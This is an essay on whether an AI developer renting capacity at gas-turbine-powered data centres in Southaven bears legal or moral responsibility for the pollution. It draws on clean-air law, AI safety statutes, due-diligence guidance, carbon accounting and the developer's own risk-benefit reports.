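The word "leases" covers a tenant only if what the tenant leases is the source of the pollution. At Southaven, the source is a gas plant that belongs to MZX Tech, about a mile from the data centre, so renting the data centre's computers isn't the same as renting the plant. The argument for holding a tenant responsible would be stronger if a developer leased a whole site, including the turbines. Anthropic rents all the capacity of Colossus 1, but the turbines reportedly still there have permits, so there may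 be no violation for which a tenant could be responsible.

A customer could also become liable by taking control. In the Michigan case, the court held the energy company DTE and two affiliates liable as operators of a subsidiary's coke plant and imposed a $100 million penalty. According to Sidley's *Parent Company Liability Under the Clean Air Act* (2026), a parent is an operator if it takes a direct part in decisions about pollution or environmental compliance, but not if it only monitors performance, approves budgets and sets general policies. The ruling concerned parent companies and does not bind courts in Mississippi, so applying it to a tenant requires some guesswork.

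By analogy, a developer that orders 300 megawatts by a certain date is probably not liable as an operator, even if the deadline makes gas the only practical choice. A developer that chooses the turbines, decides against SCR and directs when they run might well be. A lease that limits NOx and leaves the landlord to decide how to comply looks much more like a general policy than like running the plant. Lawyers could still cite the risk of liability to advise a customer to stay out of its landlord's environmental decisions, but that risk is a poor excuse for asking nothing of the landlord.

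A landlord's violation can cut a tenant's computing power even if the tenant isn't liable. For example, if the court stops the Southaven turbines, Anthropic could lose computing power at Colossus 2.

### What AI safety laws count as harm

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to have safety frameworks. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU AI Act.

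| Law or code | Size of the harm | How the harm has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | A model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evades control |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | A model enables such a weapon, or commits what would be a crime if a person did it |
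| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Close to California's definition | Close to California's definition |
| EU Code of Practice | A significant impact on the EU market, with no number | The risk is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely |

California's definition, like OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, covers risks from "development" as well as use. It still doesn't cover the harms of a power plant, because the incident must involve a model doing one of the listed things.

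A promise about pollution may not become legally binding just because a developer adds it to its framework. SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation when a large developer does not follow its framework. But the law defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so the developer could argue that a clause on turbines is not legally part of it. The possibility of a fine also gives cautious lawyers a reason to put such promises in a different document.

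The EU's Code does name the environment as a risk to consider. Signatories must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also compile a wider list of systemic risks that a model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. An appendix gives examples to consider for this wider list, including risk to the environment.

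A signatory therefore has to consider environmental risks, but it can drop them at the next stage, when it must analyse each risk on the wider list and keep only the systemic ones. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A model that helped people make a banned pesticide might pose an environmental risk of this kind. Turbine exhaust would not, because it doesn't depend on a model's abilities.

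The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A critic could reply that this links capabilities to emissions, because more computing generally means more emissions. I doubt that argument would persuade a regulator, because the threshold is only a rough sign of what a model can do. Still, a signatory has to describe to the EU's AI Office how it identified its risks, so the Office could ask why the signatory left out the environment.

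The AI Act also requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, which it defines to include serious harm to the environment. But the harm has to come from an incident or malfunction of an AI system, so harm from turbines that run as planned doesn't count.

### Energy figures under the EU AI Act

The AI Act deals with electricity more directly in its documentation rules, which require companies that provide general-purpose models to record each model's energy consumption and the computing used to train it. A company that doesn't know the energy consumption can estimate it from the computing used. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

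The Code's documentation form has an entry for the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours. If a supplier won't provide the information needed for an estimate, the developer has to state what is missing. A developer that rents its computers therefore has a reason to put energy reporting into its contracts, although the Code doesn't penalise it simply because a supplier withholds the information.

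These figures go to regulators on request and don't have to be public. They also show how much energy was used but not its source, so a model trained on Norwegian hydropower and one trained on gas turbines without emissions controls could have identical entries.

### Duties on the purchaser

Of these laws, the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive comes closest to making customers address their suppliers' air pollution. It requires very large companies to look for serious harms in their own operations and supply chains, including air pollution that damages people's health, and to prevent or reduce them. The duty extends to suppliers outside the EU, so a developer within the directive's scope could have to examine a landlord in Mississippi for such harms.

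The EU narrowed the directive in early 2026. It now applies to European companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover, and to foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in turnover inside the EU. Companies no longer have to adopt a climate transition plan, and whether victims can sue depends on national law instead of a common EU rule. National regulators can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Companies don't have to comply until July 2029, two months after Anthropic's lease of Colossus ends.

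Climate disclosure laws apply sooner but only require companies to disclose information. California's Senate Bill 253 covers companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. That must include Anthropic, whose rent for Colossus alone is more than $1 billion a month. Companies had to start reporting their Scope 1 and 2 emissions in August 2026 and must add Scope 3 in 2027. The state excused companies from the first round if they had not been collecting the data when it announced its enforcement policy in December 2024. This exemption may be why Anthropic had not published any figures by the time it sold its shares.

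Once Scope 3 reporting begins, a developer will no longer be able to omit its landlord's carbon emissions by attributing them to another company. But the law covers only greenhouse gases, so even a complete report would give residents of Southaven no information about NOx.

A companion law, Senate Bill 261, requires companies to report how climate change could affect their finances, but a federal appeals court suspended it in November 2025 while considering a challenge. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive is broader than either Californian law because it requires companies to report their significant effects on people and the environment, including pollution, as well as risks to themselves. The EU has since narrowed the directive, so foreign groups have to report only if they have more than €450 million in EU turnover and a sizeable EU subsidiary or branch, starting with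 their figures for 2028.

To protect investors, American securities law requires companies to disclose whatever might matter to them. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a climate rule in 2024 that would have made many large listed companies report Scope 1 and 2 emissions when material, but it stopped defending the rule in court a year later. An older rule still requires companies to disclose government environmental proceedings against them if the likely penalty exceeds a set amount, normally $300,000.

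SpaceX told investors in October that penalties for its missing water permits could reach $6.1 million. The public learned of the penalties from that filing before Mississippi released the details. A tenant has no equivalent duty to disclose its landlord's violations unless they are material to the tenant's own business, and very few fines are material to a company worth over a trillion dollars.

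### Limits on new data centres in Texas and New York

States can also control where data centres go and how they use the grid. Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires large new electricity users, generally those that need 75 megawatts or more, to tell the grid operator about their backup generators. In an emergency, the operator can have them switch to those generators or cut their use. This protects households from blackouts, but people near the data centre may breathe more diesel exhaust while the generators run.

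New York's pause on state permits for large new data centres goes further, preventing local harm from new sites while it lasts. But it also makes existing buildings and sites in other states more attractive, and those may be dirtier. Both states' rules apply mainly to whoever builds or connects the site, so they affect a developer that rents finished capacity through delays and higher prices.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

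Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that AI safety law should apply to developers as companies and not depend on the features of each model. They suggest that a law could cover any company whose yearly spending on AI research and development exceeds a threshold, such as $1 billion. They argue that a threshold based on one model's training goes out of date quickly, and that many of the risks come from how a company behaves, such as how well it guards its secrets and how it uses models it hasn't released. A spending threshold would also exempt small companies.

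Supervising the whole company would suit compute procurement better than the present approach. A developer signs a lease as a company, and the emissions depend on its total computing, however it divides that computing among models. A regulator could ask to see the developer's largest contracts, much as bank supervisors examine the services that banks buy from outside firms. It could check whether a landlord's staff can access the model weights, or whether the developer would still have to pay during a safety pause.

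Regulating the company would not automatically cover pollution. SB 53 already regulates the company to some extent, because its main duties depend on revenue and it requires developers to describe their internal governance. But its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out turbine exhaust. A legislature that wanted to cover exhaust would have to do so explicitly, perhaps by requiring each developer to publish the power source and permit status of every large site it uses.

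A disclosure rule like that would cost little and would let outsiders see which developer uses which plant, which they often can't tell now. I am less convinced that an AI safety regulator should set emission limits. Air regulators already know how to do that, and a limit that applied only to AI developers wouldn't cover the same turbines if they powered a bank's data centre.

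## How far is a customer responsible for its supplier's pollution?

Renting computers probably doesn't make a developer legally liable for pollution from the turbines that power them, but a company can be responsible for a harm without being liable for it. Under international standards on business conduct, a company's responsibility depends on the part it played in the harm. Carbon accounting assigns emissions according to who controls the equipment. Many people think a customer is responsible only if it made a difference, and a developer may not have made one if the supplier would otherwise have run the site for another customer.

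### Causing, contributing and being linked

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) distinguish between causing a harm, contributing to it, and being directly linked to it through a business relationship. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, makes the same distinction in its voluntary guidelines for multinational companies. Its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) applies the distinction to AI.

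A company contributes to a harm if its activities combine with someone else's to cause it, or if they lead, help or encourage another company to cause it. The contribution has to be substantial. A company is directly linked to a harm if it did not contribute to it but the harm is connected to its products, services or operations through a supplier or other business partner.

*Practical Meaning of Involvement* (2017), a draft paper by Debevoise and Enodo, sets out what each category demands.

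| Involvement | What the company should do | Example with a gas-powered data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Causes the harm | Stop it, prevent it and remedy it | The company runs the turbines |
| Contributes to it | Stop and remedy its own part, and use leverage over the rest | The customer sets a deadline that only uncontrolled turbines can meet |
| Directly linked to it | Use leverage, or try to gain some; no duty to provide a remedy | The customer rents computers that the turbines already power |

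The distinction between contributing to pollution and being linked to it therefore matters to the neighbours, because a tenant that contributed should help pay for a remedy, such as air filters or medical care. A tenant that is merely linked to the pollution need only put pressure on the landlord.

The OECD illustrates the categories with invented companies. One develops a system for detecting skin cancer and buys training images from a supplier whose workers suffer from labelling graphic pictures. The developer is directly linked to that harm. Another company sells staff-monitoring software to a customer with a record of unlawful union busting, and the customer uses it to identify and dismiss organisers. The seller contributed to that harm, partly because the customer's record made it more likely.

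The OECD's guidance covers a company that rents a data centre to an AI developer, because it counts providers of computing as suppliers of AI inputs. It leaves mining and hardware manufacturing to separate guidance. It mentions data centres that take too much water from threatened basins, but only as an example in a table about setting priorities. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* criticises the final text for failing to identify AI's many human and environmental risks. The criticism is mostly fair, since a company could read the example about water without considering air pollution.

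### Which category fits Anthropic?

SpaceX's subsidiary causes the exhaust at Southaven, and Anthropic is at least directly linked to it, because its lease covers computers at Colossus 2. The first turbines were there before Anthropic signed, so whether it has also contributed to the exhaust depends on what happened afterward.

Joshi reported a week after the lease that xAI appeared to have added more than 500 megawatts of turbines at Colossus 2 within weeks. If xAI did this to meet a delivery date in Anthropic's contract, Anthropic contributed to the pollution, much as a clothing brand contributes to forced overtime when it doubles an order without extending the factory's deadline. If xAI wanted the power for Grok, Anthropic didn't contribute. The contract would probably show which was the case, but it isn't public.

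Anthropic's involvement could also change without any new decision about turbines. The UN's commentary, reproduced in Shift's *Pillar 2*, counts omissions among a company's activities. In the skin-cancer example, the OECD warns that if the developer keeps buying images and does nothing about the workers, it may become a contributor over time. By the same reasoning, a tenant that has paid rent for six months without asking for pollution controls is more likely to count as a contributor than it was on the day it signed. Anthropic has not said whether it asked SpaceX for such controls.

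If Anthropic runs the generators it reportedly bought, it will cause their pollution, and none of these distinctions will help it.

### What a sole tenant could ask for

Leverage is a company's ability to get another company to change its practices. The OECD suggests raising the problem with the supplier's senior managers, writing expectations into contracts, tying future orders to performance, approaching regulators, and warning that the customer may leave. A company with too little leverage should try to get more. Ruggie, who led the drafting of the UN principles, adds that ending the relationship must be an option, particularly when the abuse is severe and there has been no progress in a reasonable time (Ruggie 2016).

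The OECD treats leaving a supplier as a last resort and tells companies to consider the harm that leaving might do and how crucial the supplier is. Anthropic's leverage was probably weakest when it signed, because it was short of computing power in May 2026 and few suppliers could have offered 300 megawatts within a month. Since then, it could have used its 90-day exit to bargain. Google also buys capacity from SpaceX, so the two customers could press for the same standard, although competition law limits what rivals may agree on.

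A sole tenant is in a better position to make demands than one of a hundred cloud customers, because the landlord would have to replace all its income from the site at once. It could ask for:

- a list of every generator that serves the site, with its permit or the landlord's written reason for not having one
- a limit on NOx per megawatt-hour, low enough to require SCR on every turbine
- continuous measurements from the exhaust stacks, which the landlord would publish
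- an order of use, with grid power first, controlled turbines next and uncontrolled ones only in emergencies
- a date for removing the temporary turbines, and a lower rent if the landlord misses it
- a noise limit at the nearest homes, and someone for residents to call when the landlord exceeds it
- the right to tell the public about all of the above.

Cost is a weak reason for leaving these out. Fitting SCR to the rest of the Southaven fleet would remove about 1,670 tonnes of NOx a year, on Qiang and colleagues' figures. This would cost $23 million a year at $13,500 a tonne, which is roughly the price over a 30-year life. Even at $100,000 a tonne, an assumed price for a stay of a year or two, it would cost $167 million a year, just over 1% of the $15 billion a year that Anthropic originally agreed to pay. Anthropic could use its leverage by offering to cover the whole amount, though SpaceX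 might still refuse because the equipment takes time to arrive and fitting it could interrupt the power supply.

### Whose emissions are they?

Carbon accounting was never meant to assign blame. Its purpose is to make companies' reports consistent. Most large companies follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, under which Scope 1 covers the fuel a company burns itself, Scope 2 the electricity it buys and uses, and Scope 3 everything else in its value chain. Companies usually draw the boundary by operational control, meaning the authority to set the rules for how a facility runs. (They may use financial control or their ownership share instead.)

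The same turbine can therefore appear in different places:

| Arrangement | Landlord reports | Tenant reports |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord runs the turbines and the computers | Scope 1 | Scope 3 |
| Landlord runs the turbines; tenant runs the data centre and buys the power | Scope 1 | Scope 2 |
| A power company runs the turbines; landlord runs the computers | Scope 2 | Scope 3 |
| Tenant runs the landlord's turbines and the data centre | Scope 3 | Scope 1 |

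Two companies often report the same tonne of carbon dioxide, and the Protocol allows this by design. Only Scope 1 figures can be added up across companies without double counting.

SpaceX owns the gas plant at Southaven through its subsidiary. If SpaceX also runs the plant, the emissions belong in its Scope 1. Anthropic's share belongs in Scope 2 if Anthropic controls the data centre it uses, and in Scope 3 if it buys computing as a service. Renting every chip in a building doesn't necessarily give Anthropic control, because SpaceX's staff may still run the cooling, power supply and servers.

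Control is a sensible test because the company that runs a turbine can maintain it, clean its exhaust or switch it off. But control is a matter of degree. A sole tenant that doesn't run the turbines still decides how heavily it uses the chips, and so how much gas the landlord burns. Reporting the emissions under Scope 2 or Scope 3 doesn't change that influence.

The three scopes are useful for finding out how much carbon dioxide a tenant's computing causes, provided the tenant publishes all of them. But they are a poor guide to what the tenant owes the neighbours, because they leave out NOx and because a company's responsibility for a tonne of carbon dioxide doesn't shrink when the tonne is reported under a different scope.

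### Would the site have run anyway?

The best defence of Anthropic renting a polluting site is that refusing would have deprived Claude's users of computing without reducing pollution. The turbines at both Colossus sites were there before Anthropic arrived. Developers were desperate for computing in 2026, so another tenant might have moved in within weeks, or SpaceX could have used the machines for Grok. Refusing might even have increased pollution, if the next tenant cared less about it or if Anthropic had gone to a new site with new turbines.

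Testing this defence means separating two effects of the lease. It takes capacity that someone else might have used, and its rent may pay for more capacity. For a given year:

extra pollution = E × (1 − s) + N × f

E is the pollution from the capacity the tenant rents, and s is the share of it that would have occurred anyway because someone else would have used the machines. N is the pollution from new capacity the landlord builds, and f is the share of that capacity that depends on this tenant's rent. The figures below are invented, with E and N both at 1,000 tonnes of NOx.

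| Other demand for the site | s | Extra at the existing site | f | Extra from new capacity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long queue of tenants | 95% | 50 tonnes | 5% | 50 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| Some interest | 80% | 200 tonnes | 30% | 300 tonnes | 500 tonnes |
| Little interest | 40% | 600 tonnes | 70% | 700 tonnes | 1,300 tonnes |

If many other customers are waiting to rent the same capacity, the tenant adds only a tenth of the pollution from it. If few others are interested, the tenant adds more pollution than the capacity itself produces, because its rent also pays for the next set of turbines. The more likely it is that someone else would have rented the capacity, the less expansion the tenant's rent tends to add, since the replacement would have paid rent too. But a replacement that paid less, or arrived a year later, would have financed less new capacity.

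The share f is best understood as an average over uncertain outcomes. A landlord buys turbines in batches, so a lease may change nothing or may trigger an order for a dozen. The philosopher Shelly Kagan made this point in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) about a butcher who orders chickens by the crate. Each purchase has a small chance of triggering an order for a whole crate, which can average about one extra chicken per purchase.

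The table also leaves out what happens to the tenant that loses the site. In the long-queue case, a competitor loses computing that would have produced 950 tonnes of NOx. If it replaces half of that computing at new gas-powered sites that are just as dirty, the lease adds 475 tonnes elsewhere, and the total rises from 100 to 575 tonnes. This addition doesn't apply if Anthropic would otherwise have used those new sites itself, because the two companies would have swapped sites.

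The defence is reasonably good for Colossus 1, where the turbines were already installed and reportedly had permits. But SpaceX handed over the whole data centre within a month, which suggests it had no pressing use for the machines. The defence is weaker for Colossus 2, which SpaceX was still expanding as Anthropic's expected payments grew. Anthropic's rent may not have been decisive, since SpaceX had begun that expansion before the lease and could raise money from investors. Still, the rent was large enough that an f close to zero would be surprising.

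The defence also compares renting with not renting. For most of the harm, the better comparison is with renting the same site on condition that SpaceX fitted SCR, which Anthropic could have done. Even with another company willing to move in without conditions, SpaceX might have accepted a tenant that asked for SCR and offered to pay for it.

### Replies from complicity and collective action

Some philosophers think that a person can share responsibility for a harm without making any difference to it. Bernard Williams, in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), imagined George, an unemployed chemist who objects to chemical and biological weapons. George is offered a job researching them, and if he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it. If only consequences count, George should accept. Williams thought this ignored the important idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we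 do ourselves.

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argued that people who knowingly take part in a joint project are accountable for the harm it does, whether or not their own part changed the outcome. A landlord and a sole tenant have a joint project of keeping the machines running, and both know what powers them.

This reply explains why "someone else would have done it" sounds like an excuse. It helps less in deciding how much a tenant owes or where complicity ends. Anthropic took part in running a data centre but not in the decision to do without permits, and anyone who uses electricity from a grid with coal plants takes part in something similar. Refusing to rent in order to avoid complicity can also leave the neighbours worse off, if the next tenant makes no demands of the supplier.

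The reply from collective action avoids some of these problems. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. The villagers go just as hungry, although no single bandit makes a noticeable difference to any of them. Derek Parfit argued more generally in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it does no harm by itself.

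Suppose five developers want the same site, and each correctly says that one of the others would take it. If that excuses each of them, only the landlord is responsible for a harm that the developers could have prevented by insisting together on SCR. Parfit asks what the group could have done. This is the most convincing reply to the counterfactual argument, though it doesn't tell one developer what to do when the other four won't cooperate. That developer can at least propose a common standard and say publicly that it would accept one.

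### How Anthropic handles the same argument about its models

Anthropic makes a similar argument in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company says that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic therefore no longer promises that, regardless of what competitors do, it will reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level.

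But Anthropic has also set rules for using marginal risk analysis, which it defines as arguing that its own systems' risks are relatively lower, given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk analysis, its Risk Report must cover four more subjects. If the analysis plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report, along with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

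The argument is stronger for a lease than for a new model in one respect, because two tenants can't use the same chip at once. A tenant that takes a site therefore displaces someone, whereas a new model adds to the risk from existing models. The argument is weaker for a lease in another respect, because Anthropic's definition concerns risks that other systems pose "unavoidably", and a landlord can avoid most of a turbine's NOx by fitting SCR.

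Anthropic could apply nearly all of these rules to procurement.

| Rule for models | Equivalent for a lease |
|---|---|
| Acknowledge significant absolute risk | State the site's total NOx, carbon dioxide and noise before discussing who else might have rented it |
| Compare capabilities and safeguards with competitors' | Say who else wanted the site, and what controls comparable sites have |
| Explain how the comparison affected the assessment | Give the assumed values of s and f, with reasons |
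| Describe the benefits of going ahead | Say what the computing is for, and what the alternatives were |
| Report efforts to raise awareness and encourage regulation | Report lobbying on power plants and permits |
| Get approval from the board and the Trust | The same, for any large site where this argument carries the decision |

A developer that has lobbied the government for more gas power can't easily argue that gas turbines would run whatever it did. Joshi points out that in July 2025 Anthropic urged the US government to set targets for new natural gas projects, in a paper that also supported solar and nuclear power.

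For models, the extra disclosures apply only when Anthropic decides that it is relying on marginal risk analysis. Under a similar rule for leases, a company that never publicly justified a lease would never have to disclose anything. A factual trigger would work better, such as any site above 100 megawatts that runs on gas without selective catalytic reduction or whose permits are in dispute.

Confidentiality is a difficulty because landlords don't want competitors to see their terms. Anthropic already allows redactions in Risk Reports to honour contracts, and it discloses that each redaction exists. It could redact the landlords' terms in the same way and still publish the emissions, which reveal little about the price.

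The OECD already makes a similar suggestion, that a company that stays with a harmful supplier may want to explain publicly why it stayed, how it is using its leverage and how it will monitor the supplier. The Responsible Scaling Policy's procedure would also require approval from people who did not negotiate the deal. The board would presumably be involved anyway in a contract as large as the Colossus lease, so the main extra work would be estimating the pollution and finding out what the landlord would charge to reduce it.

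## Should these harms count when a developer weighs risk against benefit?

Anthropic's rules on marginal risk analysis are part of a broader aim, which has been in its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 3.0. In the policy's introduction, Anthropic says it aims to make sure that "from the perspective of the world at large" its models' benefits exceed their costs. The world at large includes Southaven, and the pollution from powering a model is a cost of that model in any ordinary sense.

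The duty meant to carry out this aim is narrower. Each Risk Report must explain whether, and why, Anthropic believes that "the identified risks are justified by corresponding benefits". The identified risks are the catastrophic risks Anthropic has chosen to assess. A report that leaves out turbine exhaust can therefore fulfil the duty, but Anthropic cannot then show that it has met the aim. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the result, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive it afterwards.

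Anthropic appears to be the only large developer that has promised to weigh risk against benefit on a regular schedule. The other companies' frameworks mostly depend on whether safeguards bring a risk below a threshold, and OpenAI's proposed safety cases would be arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue. A company can make either argument without claiming that its models do the world more good than harm. Any company that does claim this should face the same questions as Anthropic.

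### What Anthropic has entered so far

Anthropic published the first *Risk Report* under its new policy in February 2026. The blogger thezvi goes through the 186-page August edition in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

| | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks | Sabotage by AI; automated research; known and novel chemical and biological weapons; all rated low or very low | Misaligned AI; automated research; chemical and biological weapons; all rated low |
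| Other costs | Speeding up rival developers | Speeding up rival developers |
| Benefits | Discounts for nonprofits and tools for scientists; safety practices that others can copy; research and advice for policymakers | Restricted release of a powerful model; limits on surveillance and weapons uses; support for safety laws; safety research; work on job losses |
| Result | Passes a "societal cost-benefit test" | Passes again |

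In February, Anthropic counted only the benefits it thought it added beyond the rest of the industry, so it did not count every cure that AI might help to find.

Anthropic does count compute procurement among the downsides, but because, it says, reserving compute increases the supply, which may help other developers build dangerous models sooner. It calls this effect hard to quantify but treats it as a meaningful caveat to its conclusion. In the parts of the February report on the benefits, the acceleration and the final judgement, Anthropic does not mention what powers the extra supply. It would also be awkward for Anthropic to argue that a landlord's turbines would have run anyway, since it accepts that its purchases cause suppliers to build more.

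### Arguments for counting the pollution

The simplest argument for counting these harms is consistency. All the benefits Anthropic lists depend on its staying at the frontier, which requires enormous amounts of computing. If it counts those benefits, it should also count the harm the computing does to people nearby.

Anthropic's list of benefits includes a 70% discount for a charity, which has nothing to do with preventing disasters. If the list were limited to benefits related to preventing them, Anthropic could reasonably reply that the weighing is only meant to decide whether a small chance of disaster is worth running, and that a cost of some tens of millions of dollars a year would not change the answer.

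Anthropic also counts ordinary losses when a safety measure causes them. In February it considered extending its biological safeguards to more uses of its models, but worried that this would slow useful research in the life sciences. It was unsure whether such safeguards could pass a cost-benefit test "from a societal point of view". Yet it does not count lost health against a data centre. Its treatment of jobs in August was similarly lopsided. According to thezvi, Anthropic listed its work on labour market disruption as a benefit, but the disruption itself is not one of the three threats it assessed.

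Either adding the ordinary costs or removing the ordinary benefits would make the comparison consistent. thezvi doubts that the section on benefits belongs in a Risk Report. Without that section, the report would be more focused, but Anthropic could no longer use it to claim that its work was good for society on balance.

Another argument concerns who benefits and who is harmed. Anthropic's customers and shareholders get most of the immediate gains from the computing, while the people breathing the most NO2 around Southaven are disproportionately poor and Black. Some of the computing doesn't serve outside customers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses its unreleased Model 2 heavily for its own coding and data generation. That model can benefit a family in Colonial Hills only through Anthropic's later products or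 its safety research.

A defender of the present practice can point out that a total that included the pollution would still count a dollar lost in Southaven the same as a dollar gained in San Francisco. Some economists give more weight to losses by poorer people, but they disagree about how much. A developer could more simply add a second column showing who bears each harm, without having to agree on any weights.

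The conclusion could also mislead people. A careful reader of the February report would learn on its second page of text that Anthropic considers other risks important besides catastrophic ones, but someone who sees only the conclusion elsewhere may not. Webull, for example, carried a report that Anthropic's models still passed the test in August, with the benefits of current deployments outweighing the identified risks. A reader could easily miss that "identified" leaves out other risks. Anthropic could fix this with little effort by calling the exercise a comparison of catastrophic risks and benefits, and dropping the word "societal".

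### Arguments for leaving it out

Anthropic believes that concentrating on a few risks produces better safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin" over many. It prioritizes threats that are likely and could do great damage, and to which AI adds something that other technologies don't. Turbine exhaust ranks low on both criteria, and on OpenAI's as well. Checking NOx figures would also leave specialists such as virologists less time to work on threats in their own field.

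But the virologist needn't check them, because the staff who negotiate leases could collect most of the information and a consultant could model the rest. At present, catastrophic risks mostly draw public attention away from environmental harms, rather than the reverse. Grist observes that the fear of human extinction has drowned out concern about global warming in discussions of AI.

The neighbours might have their own reasons to want these harms left out of a Risk Report. A few extra deaths a year look negligible in a document about pandemics and rogue AI, and a developer could acknowledge them in one sentence and move on. A separate report about air pollution would have to discuss them in more depth.

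Regulators know more about turbines than an AI company does and can impose the same limits on everyone, but legal pollution still harms the people who breathe it. If a regulator charged the operator for the full damage, the rent would already include that cost, and the developer would be wrong to count it again. Nobody charges xAI this way, so the developer still has reason to count the damage. Even xAI's permitted permanent plant would cause an estimated $9 million of health damage a year.

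Asthma is hard to compare with the end of civilisation, as some people object, but almost entirely because the catastrophic risk is hard to estimate. Air-quality models give estimates for Southaven that differ by a factor of about four, which is fairly precise compared with the estimates in a Risk Report. Anthropic could also list the pollution in tonnes and estimated deaths, without subtracting it from anything.

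### How the stated probability decides the result

Suppose a developer does weigh these harms against the benefits. The health cost of the Southaven turbines is about $49 million a year on the main estimate. A safety-minded developer might claim, as a benefit, that computing at this site helps it make a catastrophe slightly less likely.

In its August report, as thezvi recounts, Anthropic reckoned that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. That fits a total loss of about $20 trillion, since 1% of this is $200 billion. The net benefit of the site is then

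net yearly benefit = reduction in the yearly chance of catastrophe × $20 trillion − $49 million

| Claimed reduction in the yearly chance | Expected benefit | After subtracting the health cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $2 billion | +$1.95 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $200 million | +$151 million |
| 1 in 1 million | $20 million | −$29 million |
| 1 in 10 million | $2 million | −$47 million |

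The result changes sign if the data centre lowers the chance of a pandemic by about 1 in 400,000. No one can test whether the true figure is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, so the developer can get either result by choosing which figure to assume.

Anthropic's own figures for novel weapons show how wide the choice is. It put the chance that a particular group would attempt to design one at 1–10%, the chance of success at 1–10%, and the chance that someone would then use the weapon at 5–20% per decade. For ten such groups, multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. This matches the range that thezvi reports, though thezvi thinks even the top of it is too low. Anthropic expects such a weapon to do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19, or $200 trillion on the same assumption. If the developer says its work at the site cuts this risk by a hundredth, the benefit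 is between $10 million and $4 billion a year, and the cost of the exhaust falls within that range.

If a developer counts a lower risk of extinction as a benefit, it can outweigh almost any ordinary harm. The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, notes that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. At that value, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Suppose a site reduces the risk of extinction by a millionth of its current level. Someone who puts that risk at 20% would value the reduction at $680 million, enough to outweigh the harm from almost fourteen years of exhaust. If they put the risk at 1 in 10,000, the reduction would be worth $340,000, enough to outweigh about two and a half days of exhaust.

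Some experts would agree with each of these two people. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%, while the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, considers such an outcome much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, gave 10–20% but also told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

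These sums are also based on the assumption that the computing makes the world safer. Anthropic says it isn't obvious whether speeding up AI raises or lowers the overall risk. Faster progress may leave less time for safety research and regulation, or it may preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. If the site raised the yearly chance of a COVID-sized catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, the developer would have to add $200 million to the costs, which is more than the harm from the exhaust.

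Jones still makes a serious argument for spending money on safety, but it doesn't follow that the people of Southaven should accept harm to their lungs. He points out that the United States in effect spent about 4% of its GDP during the pandemic, through lost economic activity, to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If advanced AI is as dangerous as many experts think, spending heavily to reduce the danger makes sense.

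For most practical decisions, a developer doesn't need to know the probability of catastrophe. Claude works equally well whether or not the turbines have selective catalytic reduction (SCR) to control pollution, so the benefit of the computing cancels out when Anthropic compares the site with and without it. Anthropic can then weigh about $43 million a year of avoided health damage against the price of the equipment, which is about $23 million a year if the turbines run for 30 years and much more per year if they run only briefly. If fitting the equipment would delay the computing by three months, the developer can fairly count what it loses in those three months, but not the whole value of the data centre.

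### Is a good total enough?

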